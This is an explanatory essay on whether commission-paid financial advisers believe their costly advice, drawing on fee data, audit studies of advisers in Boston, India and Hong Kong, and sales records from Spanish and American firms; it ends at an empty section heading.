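# Commission-paid financial advisers who believe in the costly advice they give

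## How commission-paid advisers earn their money and why their advice can be costly

A financial adviser helps people decide how much to save and what to buy with the savings. Some advisers bill the client by the hour or the year. Many others don't bill the client and instead earn commissions, which are payments that depend on which product the client buys or keeps. Much of the evidence on these advisers comes from Canada. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) cites regulators' figures showing that advisers direct accounts holding roughly 80% of the country's C$876 billion in retail investments.

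These advisers mostly sell mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors. Most of those funds are expensive and do worse than cheap alternatives. Critics of the industry usually blame the commission, but *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) found that advisers held much the same expensive funds in their own savings. Such advisers might be honest and mistaken. They might also believe in the funds because of how they earn their living.

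### How the money reaches the adviser

Every fund company takes a little out of the fund each day to cover its costs. The yearly total, as a share of the fund's assets, is called the expense ratio (in Canada, the management expense ratio, or MER). The client pays through a slightly lower fund value rather than a separate bill. Part of this money goes to the adviser's firm, which pays the adviser from it.

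Most Canadian funds came in several versions with different sales charges, or "loads". Linnainmaa and colleagues describe five versions, with typical rates for the period they studied, 1999 to 2013.

| Version | What the client pays on buying or selling | What the adviser gets at the sale | What the adviser gets each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end load | A negotiable fee on buying, with a usual maximum of 5% | That fee | About 1% of the holding |
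| Back-end load | Nothing on buying; a charge on selling early, which falls to zero after five to seven years | About 5%, from the fund company | About 0.5% of the holding |
| Low load | As for the back-end load, but smaller and over sooner | A smaller payment from the fund company | A trailing commission |
| No load | Nothing | Nothing | Sometimes a trailing commission |
| F-class | Nothing | Nothing | No commission; the client pays the adviser a fee |

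The fund company pays the trailing commission every year for as long as the client holds the fund. Suppose a client puts C$50,000 into a back-end load fund. The full amount is invested immediately, so the purchase looks free. The fund company pays C$2,500 at the time of sale and about C$250 a year afterwards, and it recovers the money through the expense ratio or, if the client sells early, through the exit charge. With a front-end load at the full 5%, the C$2,500 comes out of the client's savings, and the trailing commission on the remaining C$47,500 is about C$475 a year. The adviser splits these sums with his firm. In a 2010 industry survey that Linnainmaa and colleagues use, advisers at the ten largest dealers kept 78%.

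The Tuck School of Business notes in *Does Financial Advice Cost More Than It Should?* that index funds, the cheap alternative, pay the lowest commissions. An adviser who steers his clients to the cheapest products therefore cuts his own income. He has considerable influence over what they buy, since he and the client choose the version of the fund together.

Clients may know little about this. Under earlier Canadian disclosure rules, the yearly report showed clients what they paid the dealer but left out the costs inside the fund. A newer form of the report includes those costs, according to the Nova Scotia Securities Commission.

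### Why most active funds trail index funds

An actively managed fund employs managers who pick investments to try to beat the market. An index fund holds the whole market, or a fixed part of it, so it needs hardly any research or trading.

Raw returns are a poor way to compare the two, because a fund full of shares will beat a fund full of bonds in most good years whoever runs it. Economists therefore ask what a passive portfolio with the same risk would have earned, and they call the difference alpha. In the simplest model

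$$r_{\text{fund}} - r_{\text{safe}} = \alpha + \beta\,(r_{\text{market}} - r_{\text{safe}}) + \varepsilon$$

where β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market and ε is luck, which averages zero. Take a fund with a β of 0.8 in a period when the market beats Treasury bills by 5 points a year. Anyone could have earned 4 points over bills by keeping 80% of his money in an index fund and the rest in bills. If the fund earned only 2.5 points over bills, its alpha is −1.5% a year. Gross alpha is the figure before fees, net alpha the figure after them.

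Active funds are likely to have negative net alphas. All the investors in a market together own the market, so before costs they earn its return. Index investors earn that return, so active investors as a group must earn it too, but they pay more to get it. Fund managers could still beat the market after costs if they regularly gained at the expense of amateurs, but there is little evidence that they do.

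Nelesen, Hyman and Flaherty (2026) report in *SPIVA Canada Mid-Year 2026* that 87.0% of Canadian equity funds fell behind the main Toronto share index in the first half of 2026. 98.8% fell behind over ten years, and 43.9% of the funds did not last the decade. These figures call for some caution because the scorecard comes from S&P Dow Jones Indices, whose business is indexes, and because an index, unlike a real index fund, has no running costs.

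Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) deals with the matter of costs by using actual index funds, after fees, as the yardstick. The result is less lopsided. Of the active funds on sale in the United States a decade earlier, 25% survived and beat the average index fund in their category over the ten years to June 2026. Price mattered: 33% of the cheapest fifth succeeded and 20% of the dearest. So did the type of investment, with success rates of 45% for bond funds and 13% for funds that buy large American companies. Fees are only part of the trouble, at least for shares. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, find that 71% of US equity mutual funds lagged their benchmarks over the ten years to the end of 2025 even before fees, and 87% after them. (Trading costs come out of a fund's return before anyone subtracts the fee.)

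So good active funds exist, and an adviser could reasonably reply that clients pay him to find them. But they are hard to identify in advance. The popular method is return chasing, or buying what has recently done well, but Nelesen, Hyman and Di Gioia conclude in *Canada Persistence Scorecard* that outperformance tends to be short-lived. A single year can also make active funds look better or worse than they are, so the ten-year figures deserve more weight. Only one active Canadian equity fund in ten beat its index in 2025, the worst showing in over 20 years, although Wealth Professional's *Gold's record surge left Canadian active managers wondering why they missed out* links that to a boom in gold shares.

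Canadians still mostly buy actively managed funds. *The Passive vs. Active Fund Monitor* (Kerzérho, 2026) puts the passive share of the country's retail funds at 22.6% at the end of 2025, up from 20.0% a year earlier.

### What a two-point fee does in 25 years

If C$50,000 earns 6% a year before costs and stays untouched for 25 years, it grows to 50,000 × (1.06 − *c*)²⁵, where *c* is the yearly cost. In the data of Linnainmaa and colleagues, the average client's funds had an expense ratio of 2.36%, which would leave the client with about C$122,000. At an assumed 0.2%, roughly the price of a cheap index fund, he would have about C$205,000. The difference of more than C$80,000 is larger than his original investment.

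The 2.36% is out of date. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Asset-weighted Mutual Fund Management Expense Ratios (MER)* (2025) gives 1.88% for commission-paying Canadian equity funds in 2024, down from 2.21% in 2015. At 1.88%, the client would finish with about C$137,000. The 0.2% is slightly low for someone who wants shares and bonds in a single fund, because the cheapest large provider in Morningstar's *Balanced Fund Landscape for Canadian Fund Investors* (2024) charged 0.26%. Using 0.26% lowers the final amount in the low-fee case by only about C$3,000.

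A bigger problem with the comparison is that the expensive fund's fees cover an adviser and the cheap fund's do not. According to Morningstar's *What Canadians pay for mutual funds*, the gap between the expense ratios of commission-based and fee-based versions of equity funds is roughly the trailing commission, which is typically 1% a year according to Morningstar's *Canadian investors get a below average fee experience*. If the client bought the 0.2% fund and paid an adviser 1% a year separately, he would finish with about C$161,000. On these assumptions, advice accounts for roughly half of the original gap and the fund's higher cost for the rest.

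### What else clients get for the money

Advisers do more than pick funds. Many people keep their savings in the bank because shares frighten them, and an adviser can persuade them to invest. Households with advisers own more shares, but they are also richer and better educated, so the comparison alone is weak evidence that advisers cause the difference.

Foerster and colleagues avoided this problem by using a change in the rules. In 2001 every Canadian province except Quebec began requiring fund dealers and their advisers to register and meet new standards, which made advisers scarcer. Relative to Quebec, households in those provinces became roughly 10% less likely to use one. The researchers used this change to estimate that an adviser raises the share of a household's financial assets in risky investments by 30 percentage points, among households whose use of an adviser depended on the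 rule.

If shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 30 percentage points more of a portfolio in shares adds 0.30 × 6, or 1.8, points to its yearly return. Clients paid nearly 2.7% a year in fees, including sales charges, which was about 1.7 points more than the fees on a lifecycle fund, a ready-made mix of shares and bonds that shifts toward bonds as the owner ages. The extra fees offset nearly all of the gain, which was itself a reward for bearing more risk.

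Still, the costly fund should be compared with what the client would have done without an adviser. If he had left the C$50,000 in a deposit account at 2%, he would have about C$82,000 after 25 years, roughly C$40,000 less than the C$122,000 from the costly fund.

Advisers also often claim to tailor portfolios to each client, but the evidence for this is thin. Clients' age, income, stated risk tolerance and other recorded traits explained only 13% of the differences in how much risk they took. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32%. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that advisers may help with savings goals and taxes, and may calm nervous clients. These benefits can justify paying for advice, but they do much less to justify an expensive fund, because an adviser can just as well persuade a nervous saver to invest in a cheap one.

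### What the law asks of advisers

A fiduciary must put the client's interests ahead of his own. The Canadian advisers in the 1999–2013 data only had to deal "fairly, honestly and in good faith" and recommend products that suited the client's goals and tolerance for risk. Suppose two funds hold nearly the same shares, but one charges 2.36% a year and the other 0.2%. Both would suit the same clients, so an adviser whose only duty is suitability may recommend the one that pays him more. A fiduciary would need to justify the extra cost by the client's interests.

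As of late 2026, the law on commissions varies by country. Canadian regulators stopped fund companies from paying upfront commissions to dealers on June 1, 2022, which ended new back-end and low-load sales. Ontario joined the other provinces in the ban, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario rejoins the CSA to ban mutual fund deferred sales charges*. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the regulators' joint body, banned trailing commissions only for dealers who do not check whether a product suits the client, such as brokers who only carry out orders. Advisers may still receive them, though they have been taxable since July 1, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *CRA Reverses Long-Standing Views on GST/HST Exempt Treatment of Trailing Commissions* (2026). Australia banned commissions in 2012 and the United Kingdom in 2013. The Netherlands has also banned them, according to The Motley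 Fool's *Banning Trailer Commissions Could Give Canadian Investors a Wealth of Lower-Cost Products* (2017). Investment Executive reported in March 2026 that trailing commissions persist in the United Kingdom despite the ban and that the regulator was looking at them again. In the United States, brokers may still take commissions. The Department of Labor wrote a fiduciary rule for retirement accounts in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck it down two years later.

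### Four explanations of the same advice

Suppose an adviser tells a client to put C$50,000 into the 2.36% fund. What is going on in his head?

The adviser may be a *knowing seller*, who thinks the fund is bad for the client but recommends it for the commission. Most proposals to ban commissions are aimed at advisers like him. If he earned the same on every product, his advice would improve immediately, because he already knows what better advice would be.

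The adviser may be a *pay-influenced believer*, someone who thinks the fund is good but would not think so if his pay came from somewhere else. This can happen without anyone lying. An adviser who earns his living from active funds hears a great deal from the companies that run them, remembers the clients who did well, and has little reason to look for studies that contradict his advice. He might change his mind if his pay changed, though perhaps slowly.

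The adviser may instead be an *independent believer*, who would hold the same view however he was paid. Many people with nothing to sell assume that a skilled professional must beat the average. His belief may still be false, but banning commissions would not change his advice. Only better training or a stricter licensing test would.

The remaining possibility is that the adviser tells clients what they want to hear. If a client is convinced that last year's best fund will do best again, the adviser agrees, because a client who feels contradicted may leave. Researchers looked for this, among other things, by sending undercover clients to advisers around Boston. Advisers could behave this way whatever they privately believe, and even without commissions, because an adviser who charges by the year also loses income when a client leaves.

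These cases raise three separate questions: whether the adviser believes what he says, whether his pay influenced that belief, and whether the belief is true. The performance figures are evidence only on the third question, where they are unfavorable to the typical expensive fund, so they can't be used to determine whether an adviser is lying or mistaken.

Whether advisers recommend costly funds to earn commissions or because they believe in them matters for policy. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues think the gain would be smaller, because many advisers would recommend the same funds however they were paid.

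Real advisers can be a mixture of these types, and some don't fit neatly under any of the labels. A firm that earns its money from commissions can hire people who already believe in active funds. Each of them would be an independent believer, yet commissions would explain why he has the job and a sceptic does not. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it applies to the two firms they studied, which checked little beyond the licence before taking an adviser on. They add, however, that advisers need to attract enough clients to stay in business, and someone who thinks index funds are better will have a hard time living off commissions on active funds.

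## What advisers recommend to undercover clients

A client's account shows what he bought, but not whose idea it was. If he owns an expensive fund, his adviser may have talked him into it, or he may have read about it and asked for it. An audit study avoids this problem by sending trained people to real advisers to pose as clients. The researchers decide in advance what each of these "auditors" will say about his savings and wishes, and the auditors write down what the adviser recommends. Because the researchers decide at random which adviser meets which sort of client, they can change one thing about the client and see whether the advice changes.

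### Four portfolios in Boston

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent auditors to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. They planned 480 visits and completed 284. According to Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, the auditors were professional mystery shoppers, half in their thirties and half in their early fifties. The auditors asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's plan.

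The researchers randomly assigned each auditor one of four portfolios to describe. The portfolios differed in whether good advice would also earn the adviser money.

| What the client holds | What good advice would be | What would earn the adviser most |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that have recently done well, which he wants to keep chasing | Stop chasing and hold a cheap, broad mix | Agreeing, since every switch to a new winner is another sale |
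| 30% in his employer's shares | Sell most of the shares and diversify | Selling the shares and buying funds that pay commission |
| Low-fee index funds | Leave them alone | Replacing them with active funds |
| Cash | Invest some of it cheaply | Investing it in funds that pay commission |

Holding employer shares is a well-known mistake, because a worker whose company fails can lose his job and his savings at the same time. An adviser earns money by correcting this mistake, but he also earns money by letting clients make another one, chasing returns. The index portfolio contains no mistake, so he can earn money only by making it worse. The cash portfolio shows what he suggests to a client who has no strategy.

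An adviser who corrects every error he finds would therefore argue against both return chasing and employer shares, and would tell the index investor to keep the portfolio as it is. An adviser who recommends whatever earns him commission would also advise selling the employer shares, but he would go along with the return chasing and tell the index investor to change the portfolio.

### What the Boston advisers recommended

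Advisers recommended active funds in about 50% of the visits and index funds in about 7.5%. Schoar writes that when advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

Advisers supported the client's existing strategy in 19.4% of the return-chasing visits, 9.7% of the employer-share visits and 2.4% of the index visits. The clients with index funds had the best portfolio but got the least support for it, and advisers urged 85.4% of them to change it.

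These percentages come from small samples. If the 284 visits were split about evenly, each portfolio got around 70, and the three support rates correspond to about fourteen, seven, and one or two visits. The gap between return chasers and index investors is too large to be due to chance, but on these rough numbers, chance alone could explain the gap between return chasers and holders of employer shares.

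Advisers supported return chasing more often than either of the other two strategies, and Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers encourage it. But four out of five advisers who met a return chaser did not endorse the strategy. Those who did not may include both advisers who objected and advisers who simply moved on to their own proposals.

The hardest result to explain is that advisers supported the index portfolio less than the one built on last year's winners, even though the index portfolio had little to fix. Advisers probably do always suggest changes, because a client who is told to carry on has little reason to come back, but that doesn't explain why the index portfolio got less support.

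Before recommending anything, the advisers reacted to the client's existing portfolio, and these first reactions were positive more often for the index portfolio than for the other three. This hints that some advisers recognised a sound portfolio, but it doesn't show that those who then told the client to replace it thought their own proposals were worse. An adviser might sincerely admire an index portfolio for being well diversified and still think that a good manager could improve on it. Some of the praise may also have been a sales habit, since salesmen commonly compliment a customer before contradicting him, although plain courtesy should have produced equal praise for all four portfolios.

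Advisers tailored their advice somewhat to the client. They suggested riskier portfolios to wealthier clients. They discouraged women from buying active or international funds and encouraged them to keep more of their money in liquid assets. Avoiding active funds would, on average, have saved women money.

### How far the Boston results reach

In about 30% of the visits, the adviser would not give specific advice until the client had transferred the money. If none of those visits counts toward the figures above, roughly 70% of the advisers who gave specific advice recommended active funds and 11% recommended index funds. Nobody knows what the others would have recommended. Refusing to give free advice is reasonable business practice and isn't evidence of how good or bad the later advice would be.

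The visits all took place in one metropolitan area between the rescue of the bank Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Share prices were falling and clients were nervous, which made it easier for advisers to argue that a skilled manager would protect the client from losses that an index fund would take in full. The visits are also eighteen years old, and the study is still a working paper.

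The undercover clients completed far fewer visits than planned. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise, but it biases the comparison between portfolios only if the missing visits would have turned out differently for one portfolio than for another.

Probably few real clients resemble the auditors, because people who already hold a textbook set of index funds have less need of a commission-paid adviser. The 85.4% is therefore a poor guide to the harm that advisers do to their usual clients. It is better evidence of their motives, which is why the researchers included a client whom advisers could hardly help.

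Schoar later reported, without giving figures, that advisers with a fiduciary duty to the client gave better advice than those registered only as brokers. They were less likely to move people out of index funds or to reinforce mistaken ideas about the market. This result is not in the working paper. Advisers choose how to register, so the duty may have improved their conduct or may have attracted advisers who already behaved well. Schoar takes the result as an argument for stricter fiduciary standards, which she prefers to a ban on commissions because firms might replace commissions with other side payments.

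### Life insurance agents in India

The Boston researchers had to defend the view that index funds are better for the average client. But Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, chose a market where one product is a bad choice under almost any assumptions.

Term insurance pays out if the customer dies within a set number of years, and otherwise pays nothing. Whole life and endowment policies, which cost far more, combine insurance with savings, so the customer gets money back if he survives. The researchers compared each combined policy with buying term insurance and putting the difference in premiums into government savings certificates at 8% a year.

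One of their examples is a ten-year policy from ICICI Prudential, a private insurer. The customer pays Rs. 15,140 a year. If he dies early his family gets a little over Rs. 200,000, and if he survives he gets Rs. 137,782. With the same money he could buy term insurance for Rs. 3,409 a year, which would pay his family about Rs. 2,050,000, and save the remaining Rs. 11,731. After ten years he would have

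$$11{,}731 \times \frac{1.08^{10}-1}{0.08} \approx 169{,}900$$

rupees. So he gets about ten times the cover and 23% more cash. Agents often dismissed term insurance on the ground that a customer who lived would have "wasted" his premiums, whereas whole life would at least return what he had paid. In this example it wouldn't even do that, because ten premiums come to Rs. 151,400.

The agent has a strong reason to prefer the combined policy. At one bank that sold MetLife policies, commission could reach 35% of the first year's premium on combined plans and 25% on term plans. The premiums differ even more. For a 35-year-old man who wants Rs. 500,000 of cover, the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation charged Rs. 25,186 a year for an endowment policy and Rs. 2,767 for a term policy. If the bank's maximum rates applied to those premiums, the agent would earn about Rs. 8,800 in the first year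 on the endowment policy and about Rs. 700 on the term policy.

The auditors were mostly men in their late thirties, and each memorised a script that fitted their actual family and circumstances. The researchers did not tell them the study's purpose or hypotheses, which made it harder for them to nudge an agent toward the expected answer or misremember the visit to match it. The auditors filled in a form immediately after each meeting.

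In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. Such a policy can suit some customers, because penalties for missed payments can help a person who struggles to save. The researchers therefore changed the script so that the auditor said he wanted insurance against risk and would rather do any saving at a bank. After that, agents recommended term insurance in 9% of the trial visits. In later experiments, agents recommended the inferior products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the script.

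### When agents agree with a client's mistake

In the main experiment on the quality of advice, Anagol and colleagues had some auditors describe needs that called for term insurance and others describe needs that called for whole life. Each auditor also said he was leaning toward one of the two. The researchers varied this preference separately from the needs, so the two did not always match.

Agents responded to the customer's preference as strongly as to his needs, though his preference should have made no difference if they only wanted to fit the policy to the customer. His preference swayed the advice even when he needed whole life and mistakenly asked for term. In that case, an agent could have done his duty and earned a higher commission by contradicting the customer.

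This isn't what we would expect if agents simply recommended whatever paid them most. The researchers' explanation is that contradicting a customer may lose the sale, and a small commission is better than none. The result supports the idea that some salesmen tell clients what they want to hear, but that can't fully explain their advice, because agents mostly recommended expensive policies to customers who had asked for cheap cover and no savings.

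Two further experiments varied how much the agent could expect bad advice to go unnoticed. Agents gave better advice when the auditor mentioned having already spoken to another agent, and worse advice when the auditor seemed to know little about insurance. Both results suggest that at least some agents could have given the better advice to everyone.

Each agent at the time sold for a single insurer, so the agents were closer to salesmen than the Boston advisers were. They may also have done some good that the visits did not measure. Anagol and colleagues quote an American journalist who wrote in 1906 that people "must be clubbed into" buying life insurance. If the father dies young, a family with an overpriced policy is better off than a family with none.

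### What happened when agents had to disclose a commission

On July 1, 2010, the Indian insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which combine life insurance with an investment in the markets. The rule did not cover whole life policies, which paid higher commissions. Anagol and colleagues compared visits shortly before and after that date.

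Agents became much less likely to recommend unit-linked policies. They instead recommended whole life insurance, which was also expensive but which they could sell without disclosing their commission.

This result comes closest in the Indian study to showing what agents were thinking. The rule did not change what customers needed, so an agent who had recommended unit-linked policies because he thought them clearly the best choice had no reason to stop. But he might have expected the commission to put customers off and instead recommended something he considered nearly as good. The study also compares recommendations before and after the rule, so other changes in the market around July 2010 could have contributed to the result.

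Disclosure rules are popular with regulators because they seem to let clients discount biased advice. The Indian case shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on which products it covers. Schoar is sceptical of disclosure for another reason. She says Germany's requirement that advisers explain in detail how they were paid had no noticeable effect, because an adviser can easily overwhelm the client with information.

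The journal version of the Indian study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), adds that agents seemed to aim for the largest premium the customer would pay rather than the amount of cover he needed. It also reports a later survey of agents, which found that poor advice reflected both the commissions and the agents' limited knowledge of the products. An agent who has never worked out the arithmetic in the ICICI example can recommend the combined policy in good faith, and his commission gives him little reason to work it out.

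### Securities firms and planners in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong audit compares firms that earn their money in different ways. In 2018 and 2019, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent undercover men and women to all 65 local advisory firms that served ordinary investors (*Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, 2024). The auditors said they were investing for retirement and asked for specific products. Each pretended to have high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and an interest in local or international investments.

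The researchers judged advice by how diversified it was. They could not use cost, as the Boston study had, because only three funds in Hong Kong tracked the broad local index. They counted advice as poor if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in particular companies, or only local ones. A client can spread his money to get rid of the risk that one company or city does badly, so he can't expect a higher return for bearing it. Even a client who enjoys risk would do better with a diversified portfolio of volatile shares.

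By this standard, advisers recommended only individual risky securities in 38% of visits and only local securities in 39%. The first figure was 41% at securities firms and 25% at financial planning firms. Securities firms can trade on the exchange and keep the whole trading commission, so they gain when a client buys several shares instead of one diversified fund. Financial planning firms must pass trades on to a broker and keep only part of the commission, and they also earn commissions on a wider range of products.

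The researchers matched auditors to firms at random, so the gap can't come from securities firms attracting more reckless clients. The gap is consistent with the difference in pay, but the two kinds of firm may also hire different people and train them differently, which random assignment of clients doesn't control for.

Planners gave better advice on average, but they were more likely to give poor advice to women than to men, especially to women who came across as confident, tolerant of risk or interested in local investments. Securities firms treated men and women alike. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that advisers want both to earn commissions and to keep their clients. A client who understands finance will spot bad advice and leave, so it is safer to give bad advice to someone who won't notice. They argue that planners assume their female clients know less than their male ones.

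If advisers simply disliked confident women, they should have shown it at both kinds of firm, and they didn't. The researchers also doubt that a lack of financial knowledge among advisers explains the results, because every adviser had passed a licensing examination. That argument is weak, because the Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied also had licences and still bought costly funds for themselves. The difference in the advice given to men and women is a better argument, because an adviser who sincerely believes that individual shares are the best investment should recommend them as readily to a man as to a woman who says the same things about herself.

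The auditors went to one meeting and bought nothing. Real clients might have ignored the advice, and the advisers might have improved it later, though there is no obvious reason they would have done so only for women.

### What regulators find when they send their own shoppers

Regulators also use undercover visits, usually to check whether firms follow the rules. Between March and September 2012, the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, tested the investment advice of six large retail banks. CNN (2013) reported that advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of 231 visits and in another 15% asked too few questions to know whether the product was suitable. *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013), the report on the exercise, attributes the failures to advisers misjudging how much risk customers could take, neglecting their needs and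 circumstances, and ignoring how long they wanted to invest.

About three quarters of the British visits passed. The two exercises measured different things, so this doesn't show that British advisers gave better advice than those in Boston. A costly fund can still count as suitable, so many of the recommendations that troubled the Boston researchers could have passed the British test.

A European audit gave the opposite impression. The European Commission paid for about 1,200 visits in 27 countries, and its 2011 report classed almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object that it treated recommendations of shares or mutual funds as unsuitable because they were too risky, although under standard theory most investors should own some shares. An adviser who recommended a cheap index fund to a young saver would have failed that test. Percentages from different audits can't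 be compared to show which country has the worst advisers, because each depends on what the organisers counted as bad advice.

More recent British work has covered other subjects or used other methods. On July 7, 2026, the FCA published the results of mystery shopping for basic bank accounts, which have no fees or overdraft and which the nine largest current-account providers must offer to people who qualify. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice* (2026), customers often had to bring up the account themselves before staff mentioned it. These results don't directly concern investment advice, but they are another example of customers often hearing about a cheap product only if they already know to ask.

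The FCA's February 2025 review of investment advice relied on data from 22 large advisory firms. CMS's *FCA: Ongoing financial services advice review* (2025) reports that firms carried out the periodic check on whether a client's investments were still suitable in about 83% of cases. Clients declined or did not reply in another 15%, and firms made no attempt in fewer than 2%. These figures show how often the check took place but not how good it was. An undercover client could have judged its quality only by staying with the firm for a year or more, which is one reason audits concentrate on first meetings.

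### Why a visit cannot show what the adviser believes

Audits are good evidence of advisers' conduct because they record the recommendation itself and show how it changes with the client's portfolio, mistakes or sex. They are weaker evidence of why advisers give costly advice, because several explanations that differ about the adviser's thinking predict the same recommendation.

| Finding | Knowing seller | Believer, whether or not pay influenced him | Adviser who tells clients what they want to hear |
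|---|---|---|---|
| Boston advisers urged index investors to change | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Boston advisers supported return chasers more often than index investors | Fits | Fits, if he chases returns himself | Does not fit, since he should support both |
| Indian agents gave way to mistaken preferences even when correcting them would have paid more | Fits, if an argument could lose the sale | Does not fit | Fits |
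| Indian agents moved away from a product once they had to disclose its commission | Fits | Hard to fit, unless he thought the products about equally good | Fits, if clients dislike visible commissions |
| Hong Kong planners gave women worse advice | Fits, if he thinks women are less likely to notice | Hard to fit | Does not fit, unless he humours women more than men |

Knowing salesmanship fits every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the explanation is so flexible. It can account for an agent who contradicts the client, as wanting the larger commission, and for one who agrees, as protecting the smaller one. The Indian and Hong Kong results do count against the idea that all advisers sincerely recommend what they think best. They don't show how many advisers are sincere, because an average over hundreds of visits can shift when only some of them behave strategically.

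Of the audits, the Boston one is the most relevant to mutual funds and the most consistent with advisers being sincere. An adviser who thinks that good managers beat the market will naturally find an index portfolio unambitious, tell its owner to switch, and say that the higher fee is worth paying. A seller who knows the advice is bad will say the same things, and both would claim to believe them if an auditor asked.

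A single visit also can't show whether an adviser's pay led him to believe in his advice. The researchers varied the clients but not how the advisers were paid. To learn whether a Boston adviser would have had a better opinion of index funds on a fixed salary, they would have had to change his pay and allow time for his views to change.

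## Sales records that show commissions steering recommendations

In January 2018 a Spanish investment firm changed what its advisers earned on particular funds, while the funds and the fees clients paid stayed the same. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used the firm's internal records to trace where clients' money went in *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments* (2020).

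### A Spanish firm that changed its advisers' pay

The firm runs its own actively managed funds and sells them through self-employed advisers, who get no salary. It charges clients a management fee, typically 1.5% of their holding a year, and gives the adviser part of it as a trailing commission. Before 2018, advisers who had joined before about 2010 got a larger share of the fee on some funds than on others, while those who joined later got the same share on every fund. New European rules on conflicts of interest then prompted the firm to pay all advisers a single share across all funds. This raised the longer-serving advisers' commissions on some funds and lowered them on others.

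Suppose a fund charges 1.5% and the adviser's share of that fee rises from 60% to 66%. (The firm keeps the real shares confidential.) His commission goes from 0.90% to 0.99% of the holding, a 10% rise, and the client still pays 1.5%. Battiston and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in commission led existing clients to hold 4.9% more in the fund. The effect on new clients was about three times as large.

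The records cover 165 advisers and up to 6,133 clients from 2015 to 2020. The researchers tracked each client's holding in each fund, and accounted for anything that made a fund more popular with everyone or led a client to invest more in everything. Clients began moving toward the funds with increased commissions around the time the new pay took effect. They had not been moving toward those funds beforehand, and the shift levelled off after about eighteen months. The researchers found no comparable shift among clients whose advisers' pay stayed the same.

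Advisers whose opinions of the funds did not depend on commissions would not behave this way. The funds were the same as before, so at least some advisers must have changed their recommendations because of the money. It is harder to say whether they knew it. The quick response suggests they did, since people rarely revise their opinion of a fund within a few months of hearing that it pays a higher commission. But an adviser who sells many funds probably has no firm opinion about most of them, and a higher commission might lead him to read up on one and find reasons to like it.

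The commission affected where clients put new money but had no clear effect on what they had already invested. This doesn't settle whether advisers believed their own recommendations either. An adviser who didn't believe in the product would avoid contradicting his earlier advice, and one who had recently come to believe in it might find the contradiction just as awkward.

The firm's funds ranged from shares to bonds, so the main danger for clients was ending up with the wrong mix of risk and return. Battiston and colleagues estimate that the average loss before 2018 was 6% to 9% of the client's utility, an economist's measure of how well a portfolio suits its owner. They estimate that the new pay scheme reduced this loss by a fifth to a half. These figures depend on a model that assumes advisers bias clients' expectations in proportion to the commission.

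### Payments to American brokers

The American evidence covers a far larger market but lacks a similarly convenient change in brokers' pay. *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013) uses reports that US mutual funds filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, between 1993 and 2009. The reports give the sales charges investors paid, how much of those charges went to brokers, and how much new money the funds received.

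A fund that pays brokers well may also be large or fashionable, which could itself attract money. The researchers therefore predicted each fund's payment from its size, type, recent returns, total sales charge and other traits, and found that funds that paid more than predicted attracted more money. For a typical fund, each extra dollar paid to brokers was associated with about $6.71 of new investment. Where all the brokers were independent of the fund company, the figure was $14.20. Among funds that relied on the company's own sales force, higher payments were associated with lower inflows. Pay seems to matter most when brokers can choose among competing companies' funds.

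Funds that paid brokers more also performed worse afterwards. Each extra percentage point paid to the broker was associated with a return about 0.34 percentage points lower over the next year, compared with similar funds. For independent brokers, the average payment of 2.3% of the sum invested was associated with a return 1.13 percentage points lower.

Fund companies also paid brokers out of their own revenue, partly in yearly amounts that rose and fell with the client's account. These payments also brought money into the funds. Edward Jones, a large brokerage, could sell the funds of more than 240 companies, but 95% of its fund sales came from seven "preferred" ones, which had paid it $82 million. Regulators fined it $75 million in 2004. After allowing for sales charges, however, Christoffersen and colleagues found that these payments did not reliably predict poor returns. They suggest that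 a broker has more reason to care how a fund performs if his future income depends on it.

In 1967 the SEC's chairman, Manuel Cohen, warned that differences in pay might influence a salesman's judgement "even subconsciously". The fund records are compatible with that. The funds that paid brokers more did worse, but a broker who watched his own clients' accounts could easily fail to notice, because all the factors in the researchers' model together explained only about 1.5% of the differences in the next year's returns. The records don't prove that the payments caused the inflows, because a company that pays brokers more may also advertise more.

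Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009) found that broker-sold funds investing in bonds or American shares did worse than comparable funds that investors buy directly, according to Reuter (2015). Battiston and colleagues cite similar results from European accounts, including a comparison by Hoechle and co-authors (2018) of advised clients with clients who invested on their own.

This is weaker evidence of steering. People who seek advice may know less about investing and might have done even worse alone. Fund companies may also put less effort into the funds they sell through brokers. *Broker Incentives and Mutual Fund Market Segmentation* reports that only 3.3% of fund families served both brokers' clients and do-it-yourself investors, and that funds aimed at do-it-yourself investors put more into portfolio management. A broker could therefore honestly recommend the best fund on his list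 even though it is a poor one.

### Two versions of the same bond

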